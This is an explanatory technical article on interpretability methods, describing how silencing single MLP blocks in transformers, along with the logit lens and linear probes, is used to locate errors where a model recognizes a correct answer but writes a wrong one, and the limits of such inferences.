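# Silencing single MLP blocks to locate why a transformer gives a wrong answer, and the limits of single-block repair

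## What silencing an MLP block does, and what a repair could show

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which most papers call the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"). A transformer sometimes writes a wrong answer to a question even though another measurement on the same model points to the right one. For example, it may give the right option the highest likelihood when an experimenter scores the listed options one by one, but write a different option when asked outright. To find where in the network such an error arises, researchers can switch off one MLP block at a time and check whether this repairs the error, meaning that the model now writes the right answer.

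Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, tried this on six cases, with models from 0.5 billion to 31 billion parameters. They chose a set of such failures for each case in advance, and silencing one MLP block per case repaired between 68 and 92 percent of them. The paper is a preprint from August 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

### The residual stream and the two parts of a layer

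A transformer first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the model (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model). Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream, and each token position has its own. For one layer at one position,

h_after = h_before + attention output + MLP output

where h stands for the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions: it computes its output at one position from the streams at that position and at earlier ones. The MLP block processes each position separately, so anything it uses from elsewhere in the text must already have arrived through attention.

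The order of the two parts matters for what follows. In the models that Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, analyse, the attention output enters the stream first, and the MLP takes the updated stream as its input:

attention output = Attention(Norm(h_before))

MLP output = MLP(Norm(h_before + attention output))

"Norm" rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP block. Within a layer, the MLP output depends on the attention output, but not vice versa.

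### Logits, the logit margin and the logit lens

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream again and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

For a question with one right and one wrong candidate answer, most of the information is in the logit margin, which is the logit of the correct answer token minus the logit of the wrong one. The model prefers the correct token to the wrong one when the margin is positive, and the reverse when it is negative. The correct token is e^margin times as probable as the wrong one, so a margin of +1 means it is about 2.7 times as probable. When the answers run over several tokens, the margin usually refers to the first token at which they differ.

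The same output matrix also works, up to a point, on the residual stream before the last layer. The logit lens applies the final rescaling and the output matrix to the stream after, say, layer 12 of 32, to show which token scores highest at that depth. It works because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the vectors in roughly the same coordinates from layer to layer, though this is not guaranteed. In some models the lens returns nonsense through the early layers, and the stream may well contain information in a form that the output matrix does not pick up. So when the lens does not show the right answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is absent.

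Because the stream is a sum, we can also split the final margin into contributions. Let u_right and u_wrong be the rows of the output matrix for the two candidates. Apart from the last rescaling, the margin is the dot product of (u_right − u_wrong) with the stream, and an MLP block's direct contribution is the dot product of (u_right − u_wrong) with the block's output. A block with a negative contribution pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It may do so by lowering the correct token's logit or by raising the wrong token's. Both have the same effect on the margin, and both are called answer suppression.

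### Silencing compared with other interventions

Silencing an MLP block means setting the MLP output to zero at one layer while the rest of the model runs as usual. At that layer the equation shrinks to

h_after = h_before + attention output

Silencing a block does not change the model's weights, and the experimenter can undo it at any time. Every later layer still runs, but on the altered residual stream. Silencing the block at all token positions affects the answer in two ways. It removes the block's addition to the stream at the position where the model writes its answer, and it alters the streams at earlier positions, which changes what later attention blocks carry over from them.

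Deleting a whole layer removes both the attention and MLP terms, leaving h_after = h_before. Zhang and colleagues delete a layer either throughout the run or only while the model processes the prompt, to see how much the generated text depends on what the layer did at the start. An experimenter cannot tell from deletion which half of the layer mattered. Silencing each half in turn gives two tests that are not symmetrical, because silencing attention also changes the MLP's input and therefore its output, while silencing the MLP does not change what the attention block in that layer computes.

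Activation patching replaces a block's output with the output that the same block produced in another run, for instance on a similar prompt that the model answers correctly. It tests whether the difference between the two runs passes through that block. Weight editing, by contrast, changes the model itself for every future input. Hase and colleagues found that the layer to which patching traces a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists this result among the known pitfalls of such interventions. Similarly, a block may be a poor place for a permanent change even if silencing it repairs an error.

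The choice of zero is a convention. A transformer has no built-in "off" value for a block, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement for the block's output, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the rest of the network. Mean-ablation instead substitutes the block's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resampling substitutes its output on some other input. A component's output can be split into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean-ablation removes only the deviation. If zeroing a block repairs an error and mean-ablation does not, the error probably comes more from something the block adds to every prompt than from its response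 to the particular question.

How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on how much of the network one removes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified the components that a prediction needs. Removing them gave results within seven points of each other for the three replacement values. When only those components were kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros did better because zeroing the rest of the network also deleted whatever had opposed the prediction, so the token's logit could come out higher than in the intact model. Silencing one block deletes far less, but it can repair an answer in the same way. Li and colleagues do not state in their main text which value they put in place of a silenced output, though "silenced" would ordinarily mean set to zero.

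### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A model answers C to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. The logit lens gives a margin of B over C of +1.2 just before the MLP block of some middle layer. The block adds −2.0, which takes the margin to −0.8. The later blocks together add +0.3, so the final margin is −0.5 and C is about 1.6 times as probable as B.

Silencing the block removes its −2.0 contribution to the margin. If the later blocks behave as before, the final margin is 1.2 + 0.3 = +1.5, which makes B about 4.5 times as probable as C, and the model answers correctly.

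The later blocks may behave differently because their input has changed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, and that the amount it cancels changes when one scales or removes that contribution. For the model to keep answering C in the invented case, the later blocks would have to subtract more than 1.2 instead of adding 0.3, which would be a large change but not an implausible one.

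Conversely, silencing a block might repair the answer even when the logit lens shows no drop there. Suppose the block adds nothing to the margin directly, but the later blocks take away 1.7 because of something it wrote into the stream. The final margin is again −0.5. So the −2.0 is a reason to try the experiment on this block, but we can't infer the result from it.

### Three claims that a repair might support

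If silencing a block restores the right answer, one might conclude that the block affects this error, that it is the main cause of the error, or that its function is to suppress answers. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, and it is easy to move from the weakest to the strongest without noticing.

A repair is nearly enough by itself to show that the block affects the error, because the experimenter changed one thing and the answer changed. A single repair could still be a fluke, since a model nearly evenly split between two answers may switch under almost any disturbance. Repairing a large share of a set of questions chosen in advance is much stronger evidence. *Thinking Sparks!* treats even a strong result from zeroing only as evidence that the component is necessary "under complete removal". For a repair, this means that the error disappears when the block is removed,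 though the error may also need several other blocks.

Calling the block the main cause requires a comparison with those others. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) makes such a comparison for sign errors in mathematics. It removes single attention heads, then single MLP layers, and finally a whole group of late MLP layers at once, and measures how much the lead of the written sign shrinks. Outside the Llama model, no single MLP layer reduced that lead by more than 0.63 logits, while removing the group reduced it by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of the five models. Someone who tested just one of those layers could have found a real effect but would have been wrong to call the layer the source of the error. Li and colleagues make some of the comparisons needed, with the attention block of the same layer and with the whole layer, and they also provoke the error in questions that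 the model normally gets right. They claim only that the intervention "localizes one cause of failed realization", where realization means actually producing the correct answer.

The claim about function concerns what the block does in general, not what happens when it is missing. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether the effect of removing a part shows what the part does. A speaker on Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, gives the example of a radio that howls after someone removes a part. The part was not necessarily a howl suppressor, because without it the radio is a different system, in which each remaining part works under new conditions. If removing a block produces the right answer, concluding that the block suppresses right answers is the same kind of inference.

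Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested such reasoning on a machine whose workings engineers know completely, the processor of an early video game console. They simulated the chip, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing some of the others stopped only one game. Those last transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to depend on and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stops only that game.

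Silencing an MLP block could repair an answer even if the block doesn't specifically suppress correct answers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found in a study of factual recall that late MLP layers act to lower the most likely token. Such a block would lower whichever answer was ahead, correct or wrong. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that one layer proposes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. For the last group of digits in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" into the residual stream, and the next might delete the first two. Even a block that did this well on most text would sometimes delete the right candidate, and silencing it in those cases would look like removing an answer suppressor. Telling these accounts apart would require measuring what the block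 writes on ordinary text and on questions the model answers correctly, to see whether it lowers correct answers in particular or whichever candidate is ahead.

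## Collecting wrong answers that the model already has right internally

Before silencing any blocks, an experimenter needs questions that the model answers wrongly even though the right answer comes out ahead on another measurement. Li and colleagues select these questions with two measurements. In direct generation, the model answers normally and a fixed rule grades its answer. In recognition, the experimenter computes the likelihood the model gives to each listed option and checks whether the right one is highest. A question enters the failure set if the model gets it right in recognition but wrong in direct generation.

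They fix the failure set before any intervention, because choosing the questions afterwards could favor those that happened to respond. They later use a separate healthy panel of questions the model answers correctly to check what the intervention breaks. In each of their six cases, 103 to 218 questions qualified, and they tested 40 to 150 of them.

Such failures are not always common. Li and colleagues collected 303 evaluation records, each giving a recognition score and a direct-generation score for one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) on one task. Thirty-five records met the failure criterion. Some combinations of checkpoint and task appear more than once. With repeats removed, 27 of 284 combinations met the criterion, or just under one in ten. Because these figures count evaluations rather than questions, we can't tell from them what share of a typical model's wrong answers are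 of this kind.

Researchers can also produce such failures deliberately. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned the model Qwen3-8B by removing half of its weights. They kept only questions that the intact model answered correctly both when writing the answer and when choosing from options, which showed that the model had the answer before pruning. For 12 percent of these questions in English, 39 percent in Swahili and 50 percent in Bengali, the pruned model could still pick the right answer but could no longer write it. One of Li and colleagues' six cases is also a pruned model.

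Some wrong outputs don't match any of the possible answers. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assign words to keys (KEY1 is "apple", KEY2 is "banana"), added filler text and then asked for one of the words. With 256 filler tokens, 35 percent of a small Qwen model's errors were outside the set of roughly 50 candidate words. If a failure set contains many errors like these, silencing a block may appear to restore correct answers when it has only made the model respond in the right format.

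### Realized and reachable questions

Li and colleagues call a question realized if the default procedure answers it correctly. They call it reachable if a stated probe finds the right answer within K tries. "Probe" here means a search procedure, such as drawing several answers at random, and not the trained classifiers described further on. For question i, let g_i(a) be 1 if answer a is correct and 0 if it is not. Let y_i be the default answer and c_i(1), …, c_i(K) the answers the probe returns. Then

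d_i = g_i(y_i)

o_i(K) = the largest of g_i(c_i(1)), …, g_i(c_i(K))

The question is realized if d_i = 1 and reachable if o_i(K) = 1. Reachability depends on the probe, the answer format and K, so a question that is unreachable with 8 tries may be reachable with 200.

Repeated sampling is the simplest such probe. Li and colleagues drew eight answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 150 grade-school maths problems. The default procedure got 13.3 percent of the problems right, at least one of the eight answers was right for 44.7 percent, and the most frequent answer was right for 18.7 percent. The model could therefore produce many correct answers that it did not normally give, but it usually did not produce them often enough for a vote to select them.

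A sampled right answer is direct evidence that the model can produce it without seeing it in a list. It is weak evidence that anything inside the model favours that answer, and on multiple-choice questions it is almost no evidence. Random guessing among four options finds the right one at least once in eight tries with probability 1 − (3/4)^8, or 90 percent. With two options, the probability is 99.6 percent. Luck explains much less on maths problems, where the answer could be almost any number.

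Li and colleagues do not assume that a model that recognizes an answer can produce it, or that sampling would find it. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this caution is right. Bengali had the highest share of questions whose answers the pruned model could recognize but not produce, yet ten samples recovered 12 percent of its failures in Bengali, compared with 59 percent in Swahili. The comparison is rough because the sampling test also included questions that the intact model had failed.

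### Recognition and lucky guesses

Recognizing an answer is easier than writing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the difference to that between picking a name from a list and remembering it. It also points out that checking an answer usually means choosing among a few tokens, while writing one means getting a sequence right from the whole vocabulary. So a model may do better at recognition even if no component is suppressing the answer.

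*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) removes part of this difficulty. Across 18 models, a classifier trained on the models' internal states identified the right answer to questions about mythology in 79 percent of cases. The models picked it from a list in 67 percent and wrote it unaided in 26 percent. The classifier and the list both had ten options, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on each. The paper attributes the drop from 67 to 26 percent to suppression during generation. That may be right, but writing an answer unaided is also harder than picking one from a list, and giving the classifier and the list the same number of options does not control for that.

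The list also helps by putting the right answer in the prompt, not by showing the model what an answer should look like. In Wen and colleagues' tests, written accuracy was 46.9 percent without a list, 75.8 percent with a list that included the right answer, and 42.2 percent with a list of only wrong options. When they used wrong options spelled similarly to the right answer, the share of questions whose answers the pruned model could only recognize was 26.5 percent instead of 27.2, so easy wrong options do not seem to explain the result.

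A more basic problem is that a model can pass recognition by luck. If it has no information about a question and picks an option at random, it passes half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Two of Li and colleagues' six cases use PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question.

How many lucky guesses end up in the failure set depends on how often the model really does recognize the answer. Suppose that among the questions it answers wrongly, it truly recognizes a share r and guesses on the rest, and that a guess passes with probability g. The share of lucky guesses in the failure set is then

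(1 − r)g / (r + (1 − r)g)

The table gives this share for two values of r, assuming that true recognition always passes and that guesses in different option orders are independent.

| Recognition test | Guess passes | Lucky guesses in the set, r = 20% | Lucky guesses in the set, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, one order | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Two options, right in both orders | 25% | 50% | 20% |
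| Four options, one order | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Four options, right in at least 3 of 4 orders | 5.1% | 17% | 5% |
| Four options, right in all 4 orders | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) uses the three-out-of-four rule. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, as open questions and as multiple choice with the options in four rotated orders. A wrong open answer counts as a near miss if the model picks the right option in at least three of the orders. A model guessing at random would do so with probability 4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256, or 5.1 percent, compared with 25 percent for a single order.

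Near misses made up 60 percent of wrong answers for Llama-3.1-8B, 54 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 52 percent for Gemma-2-9B, far more than guessing would produce. For the small Llama-3.2-1B, they made up 6 percent, about what guessing would produce.

This calculation assumes that the model's guesses are independent across rotations, and they may not be. A model that always chooses the first option is right in exactly one of the four rotations and never passes, so the rule works better in this case than the calculation suggests. But a model that picks whichever country is mentioned most often in its training text will pick it in every order, so it passes whenever that country is right.

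Rana has some evidence that the near misses are not just luck. For each possible answer, he averaged the residual streams of the questions to which the model gave that answer, producing a centroid. He then ranked the centroids from nearest to farthest from the stream of each wrongly answered question. At the layer where the model's answer first becomes readable, the right answer's centroid typically ranked first or second for near misses and between fourth and eighth for other errors. Even in Llama-3.2-1B, a randomly chosen near miss had a better rank than a randomly chosen other error 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. However, that model had few near misses, and a general preference for common answers could also produce a good rank.

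Lucky guesses do not necessarily lower the repair rate. The model ranked the right option first on every question in a failure set, so an intervention that only makes the written answer match the top-ranked option would repair all of them, including those on which the model guessed. One way to check would be to run the intervention on questions where the model writes the right answer but ranks a wrong option first. If silencing the block makes those written answers wrong, it is making the two measurements agree rather than recovering correct answers.

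### When the right answer is readable but too weak

The logit lens doesn't need a list of options or any training. But a high score for the right token can be weak evidence that the model has the answer internally. After a question about someone's birthplace, for example, many cities may score well, including the right one.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) therefore compare the right answer with up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. They count the right answer as readable if its first token's best score in the middle layers is higher than the best score of every competing answer. The right answer was readable for 23 to 42 percent of the questions where the model's final output did not rank the answer's first token highest.

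They repeated the test with two other readers. One learns to translate each layer's stream into the form it takes at the last layer, and it found 33 to 43 percent of the failures readable. The other, a trained probe, found 27 to 31 percent. The same kind of probe still gave 10 to 15 percent when trained with a randomly chosen candidate marked as right, which is roughly the rate expected from picking one candidate out of nine. A good part of the trained probe's total is therefore what chance would produce. All three readers agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of the failures, so although the overall rates look similar, failure sets built with different readers would differ in many of their questions.

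They next test whether such an answer is too weak at the final readout. They measure the logit margin between the right token and its strongest competitor, then change the final residual stream. Raising the right token's support to its median level in the model's successful answers made it the top token in 83 to 92 percent of failures. A random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6 percent, and setting the competitor's support to its usual level in successful answers did so in 3 to 8 percent. By this measure, the right answer usually has too little support, and an unusually strong competitor alone seldom explains the failure.

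This is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge than it may appear, because the edit adds the right answer's own output direction, so the experimenter supplies the information. The edit also worked on failures where the right answer was not readable in the middle layers. When Ruscio and Thompson paired readable with unreadable failures that had a similar initial margin, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. Being readable in the middle layers does not seem to mean that the model is close to outputting the answer.

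A correct first token also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When the model continued writing after the edit, the full answer was correct in only 31 to 38 percent of the failures. A repair rate based on first tokens could therefore be far higher than one based on complete answers.

The lens is also easy to implement incorrectly. An earlier version of the paper applied the final rescaling twice, and in one Qwen model the lens's top token then matched the model's own only 16 percent of the time. The corrected version withdraws a conclusion that rested on this error. Applying the lens after the last layer, where it should reproduce the model's output, is a simple check for such mistakes.

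### What a trained probe can and cannot show

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict the right answer from saved residual streams. It can detect information that the output matrix misses. In Karim and colleagues' task with keys and words, a probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the right word in 74 percent of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

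They describe the difference in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Let V be the right value, H the residual stream at the answer position and Y the model's choice among the candidates. Then

available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

The model computes Y from H, so the used information cannot exceed the available information. A probe also computes its output from H. If the probe's output carries more information about V than Y does, the model has left some of the available information unused.

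The argument is valid, but an answer can be "available" in the residual stream without the model having computed it. A residual stream that contains the numbers 327 and 471 contains all the information needed for their sum, and a sufficiently flexible probe could do the addition itself.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested whether probes do the addition themselves, using three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B. Several kinds of probe recovered the first digit of the true sum from the late layers with over 90 percent accuracy, on a set where half the model's answers were wrong. Probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but they could read the sum only in much later layers. If the probes were adding, they should have recovered the sum wherever both numbers were readable. Sun and colleagues conclude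 that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, in which case they are not reading a finished answer.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In the same experiment, a simple linear regression did poorly but a probe that reads an angle did well, because the model arranges the digits roughly in a circle.

Other controls deal with different ways a probe can mislead. Counting offers good examples, since several studies read the right count from models that gave a wrong one. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) did this for bracketed lists in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) did it for repeated words, and *RepProbe* (2026) for repeated actions in videos.

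Shuffling the labels before training shows how well a probe can do when the stream has no relation to the answer. Ait Hou and colleagues got about 7 percent accuracy this way, close to the 1 in 13 expected by chance with 13 possible lengths. The control can detect a probe that memorizes its training examples, but not one that computes the answer from other information in the stream, because shuffling also destroys the relation between that information and the labels.

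Testing the probe on counts held out of training shows whether it has learned a general quantity. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. Its average prediction levelled off at around 10, so it did not generalize beyond the training range.

A third control is a probe for the answer the model gave. If that answer is as readable as the right one, the right answer does not stand out in the stream. In the addition experiment, both were readable at similar rates, and Sun and colleagues could use disagreement between the two probes to detect errors. In the counting models, the right count was easier to read than the wrong one the model wrote, though the difference was less clear in the OLMo and Llama models.

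Ait Hou and colleagues also warn against relying on the number of questions on which the probe is right and the model wrong. An accurate probe and an inaccurate model produce a large overlap even if the two are unrelated. For OLMo 2 32B, the probe was right on 96 percent of questions and the model was wrong on 70 percent. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on 67 percent of questions, and they actually coincided on 66.5 percent. The probe's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, compared with the controls, is more informative.

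None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe reads. *RepProbe* argues that the count is available in a form the output matrix could read, because a linear probe on the last layer has no more capacity than the output matrix, which is also linear. However, the output matrix is fixed, and it may read different directions in the stream from the one the probe learned.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested this in six open models that count identical items. They shifted the final token's residual stream along the direction from which they could read the count, so that the count they read from it changed. The model's answer almost never changed. When they replaced the entire last-layer stream at that token with the stream from another prompt, the model gave the first token of the other prompt's answer. The readable direction therefore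 did not determine the answer at that position. It may matter more earlier in the network, since shifting the stream along it across the positions of the counted items changed the answer in three of the six models.

Rana's centroids did better in a similar test. Late in the network, moving the stream from the wrong answer's centroid to the right answer's corrected 83 to 97 percent of the errors he tested, compared with 2 to 4 percent for random moves of the same length. He concedes that such large moves so close to the output could write the answer into the stream directly. A more telling result is that similar moves almost never worked before the layer at which the answer becomes readable, even when he made them much larger, as he did in the smallest model.

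## Searching the layers for the block responsible

After assembling a failure set, the experimenter silences each layer's MLP block in turn to find the one whose silencing restores the most right answers. In the procedure below, the experimenter then scores the chosen block on questions that were not used to choose it, a precaution that is easy to skip.

1. Fix the failure set and the healthy panel before running any intervention.
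2. Split both at random into a search part and a test part.
3. Silence the MLP block of the first layer and run every question in the search part. Restore the block, then do the same for each of the other layers.
4. For each layer, record the repair rate (the share of failure questions the model now answers correctly) and the breakage rate (the share of healthy questions it now answers wrongly).
5. Choose one block by a rule written down in advance, such as the highest repair rate among blocks that break at most 5 percent of the healthy panel.
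6. Silence that block on the test part, once, and report both rates.

For a model with L layers, n failure questions and m healthy questions in the search part, the sweep takes L × (n + m) runs, plus n + m runs of the unmodified model. With 32 layers, 40 failure questions and 100 healthy ones, the total is 4,620 runs. If the answer is a single token, each run is one forward pass through the network. A written solution of 200 tokens needs 200 passes, so the same search would take 924,000 passes, although all but the first pass in each run process only one new token. For single-token answers, the experimenter can avoid about half the computation by reusing results from the unmodified run, because the layers below the silenced block compute exactly the same values.

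### Replacement value, positions and score

Zeros are the easiest replacement for a block's output because they require no reference data or tuning. But McGrath and colleagues point out that a network doesn't normally encounter a missing block unless layers were randomly dropped during its training. Later blocks may then go wrong because their input is unlike what they received in training, regardless of what the silenced block contributed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports this problem in cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task. The model needed more components to maintain performance when the removed parts were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

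Replacing a block's output with its mean disturbs the later blocks less, but the prompts to average over have to be chosen. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. A mean taken from a small or one-sided reference set can bias the model toward a particular answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh silences a block while the model counts repetitions of one word, and takes the mean from prompts that ask for a count of ten different words. That mean could favour numbers around ten. For multiple-choice questions, a reference set with equally many A, B, C and D answers would reduce this risk.

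Replacing a block's output with outputs sampled from other prompts avoids using a fixed average, but McGrath and colleagues note that the experimenter must then average the effects of several draws, which multiplies the computation required.

One can also multiply the block's output by a factor between 0 and 1. This disturbs the model less than zeroing and shows how much of the block's contribution must be removed before the answer changes. In the invented example with a contribution of −2.0, any factor below 0.75 would repair the answer if the later blocks behaved as before. However, tuning the factor adds another way to find a good result by luck.

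These choices can affect which components a search ranks first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small by removing them one at a time. The ranking scored 0.60 when zeros replaced a head's output and 0.75 when means did, and resampled and random values gave scores in between. These results come from attention heads in one small model, so the difference may not be the same size for MLP blocks.

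A block can be silenced at every token position or only at the last. Silencing it only at the last position leaves in place its output at earlier tokens of the question. If silencing it at every position repairs an error but silencing it only at the last does not, the error probably started at an earlier token. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* never silences a component at the first token, because its output there is the same for every prompt and cannot carry information about the question.

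For a one-token answer, the intervention covers only the prompt, since the model computes that token at the prompt's last position. For longer answers, the experimenter can restore the block once the model starts writing or keep it silent throughout. Restoring it tests whether the error came from how the model processed the prompt. Keeping it silent is a stronger intervention, but it can introduce a new mistake at any token of a 200-token solution.

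The last choice is how to score the result. Counting corrected answers tests a repair claim directly, but it misses changes in the logits that are too small to change the answer. When *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* removed single attention heads, the wrong sign's lead shrank by up to 0.46 logits, but the sign the model wrote almost never changed. Zeroing a late MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B moved the margin 2.25 logits towards the correct count of ten words, but the model still answered 14.

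Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied models that miscount the letters in a word. They also give reasons for preferring logits to probabilities. One can split a logit margin, but not a probability, among components, and the same change in the margin changes the probability by different amounts depending on where the margin starts. With two candidates, raising the margin by 3 logits raises the right answer's probability from 0.2 to 5 percent if the margin starts at −6, but from 18 to 82 percent if it starts at −1.5.

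The margin has its own weakness because it compares the right answer with only one wrong answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the MLP block at layer 14 changed the model's count of twelve words from 8 to 16. The margin of 12 over 8 may well have improved, but the answer was still wrong. Datta and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the correct count with the average of its two strongest competitors. It seems best to record both the margin and the complete answer, and to base the repair rate on complete answers.

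### A cheaper screen with the logit lens

A full sweep repeats every question once per layer. The logit lens can produce a list of suspects from a single run per question. The experimenter reads the margin at three points in each layer:

m0 = margin before attention

m1 = margin after attention and before the MLP

m2 = margin after the MLP

The attention block then accounts for m1 − m0 and the MLP block for m2 − m1. An MLP block is a candidate if m2 − m1 is strongly negative, especially if the margin changes from positive to negative. The change of sign matters because the lens rescales the stream before each reading, so a block that writes a large vector unrelated to either answer can shrink the margin but cannot reverse its sign.

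Venkatesh uses a simpler version that records only the highest-scoring number at each point. When Llama-3.2-1B counts ten repetitions of "apple", the readings at layer 14 are 12, 12 and 8, and the model answers 8, so the MLP block at that layer is the obvious candidate. In Llama-3.2-3B, the wrong answer, 14, appears after the MLP at layer 11, disappears at layer 12, returns at layer 22, is replaced by 10 at layer 24, and returns permanently at layer 26. These readings point to several blocks but don't show which of them the final answer depends on.

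Silencing the layer 14 block in the smaller model did not produce the right count. With ten words, the model still answered 8. This is not very surprising, because the leading number in the stream before the block was 12. The block had replaced one wrong answer with another, so removing it could not uncover the right one. The leading number there was also 12 for every other list length tested from 8 to 15, so it did not track the count.

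The lens also doesn't show what later layers do to the stream. When Venkatesh reworded the question for Llama-3.2-3B as a request for a tally, the reading was 8 both before and after the MLP at layer 26, but the model correctly answered 10, so the last two layers must have changed the result. *PatchLens* (2026) makes the general point that the lens shows what is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses or will output.

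Screening with the logit lens will tend to favour late blocks, even if early ones matter as much, because the lens works poorly at early layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared it with a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. At the fourth layer, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first 5.0 percent of the time, while the tuned lens did so 11.7 percent of the time. The two agreed at the last layer.

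*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) conjectured that the MLP blocks in layers 28 to 35 were suppressing one of two answers. Interventions on the whole residual stream had suggested that something late in the network was doing so, and attention did not seem to account for it. But patching each block's output at the final token showed no such suppression, and the MLP blocks that had an effect mostly raised the right answer. Datta and colleagues' screen also points to MLP blocks in the last layers, but they did not test whether silencing one of them restores the count. A screen is best used to decide which blocks to silence first. If there is enough compute to silence every block in turn, the screen can still help explain the sweep's results.

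### What the sweeps found

Li and colleagues ran full sweeps on pruned versions of two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repair rate peaked sharply at 96.6 percent at layer 20. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was spread more broadly across layers, with 72.5 percent at layer 16 and 65.0 percent at layer 12. The Llama peak is higher than the repair rates for their six main cases, which range from 68 to 92 percent, so it must come from a different model or a different set of questions.

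The two shapes support different conclusions. A sharp peak means that removing this block does something that removing its neighbours does not. In the Qwen sweep, the two repair rates add up to 137.5 percent, so if they come from the same questions, removing either block alone repaired at least 37.5 percent of those questions. Perhaps the error passes through both blocks in sequence and removing either one interrupts it, or perhaps the model was close to the right answer and several kinds of disturbance were enough. The repair rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but under either one it would be wrong to call layer 16 the only source of the error.

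Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, searched for the blocks responsible for another kind of failure. They took 677 grade-school maths problems and reworded each without changing its meaning, by replacing the names or writing "$5" as "5 dollars". Three models answered the original correctly and the reworded version wrongly in 29 to 45 percent of the pairs. For the first 60 such failures in each model, Han and colleagues zeroed the attention block and the MLP block of each layer separately. The table gives the MLP results, and its last column is the average number of repairing blocks divided by the number of layers.

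| Model | Layers | Questions repaired by at least one MLP block | Repairing MLP blocks per question | Average repair rate of one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 0.78 | 2.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 46 of 60 (77%) | 4.95 | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 29 of 60 (48%) | 2.15 | 7.7% |

The 77 percent for Llama-3 and Li and colleagues' repair rates measure different things. Han and colleagues count a question as repaired if silencing any one of the 32 blocks repairs it, so each question has 32 chances and the block can differ between questions. Li and colleagues silence the same block for every question in a case. The average block in Llama-3 repaired 15.5 percent, so the rate for the best block could be anywhere from 15.5 to 77 percent.

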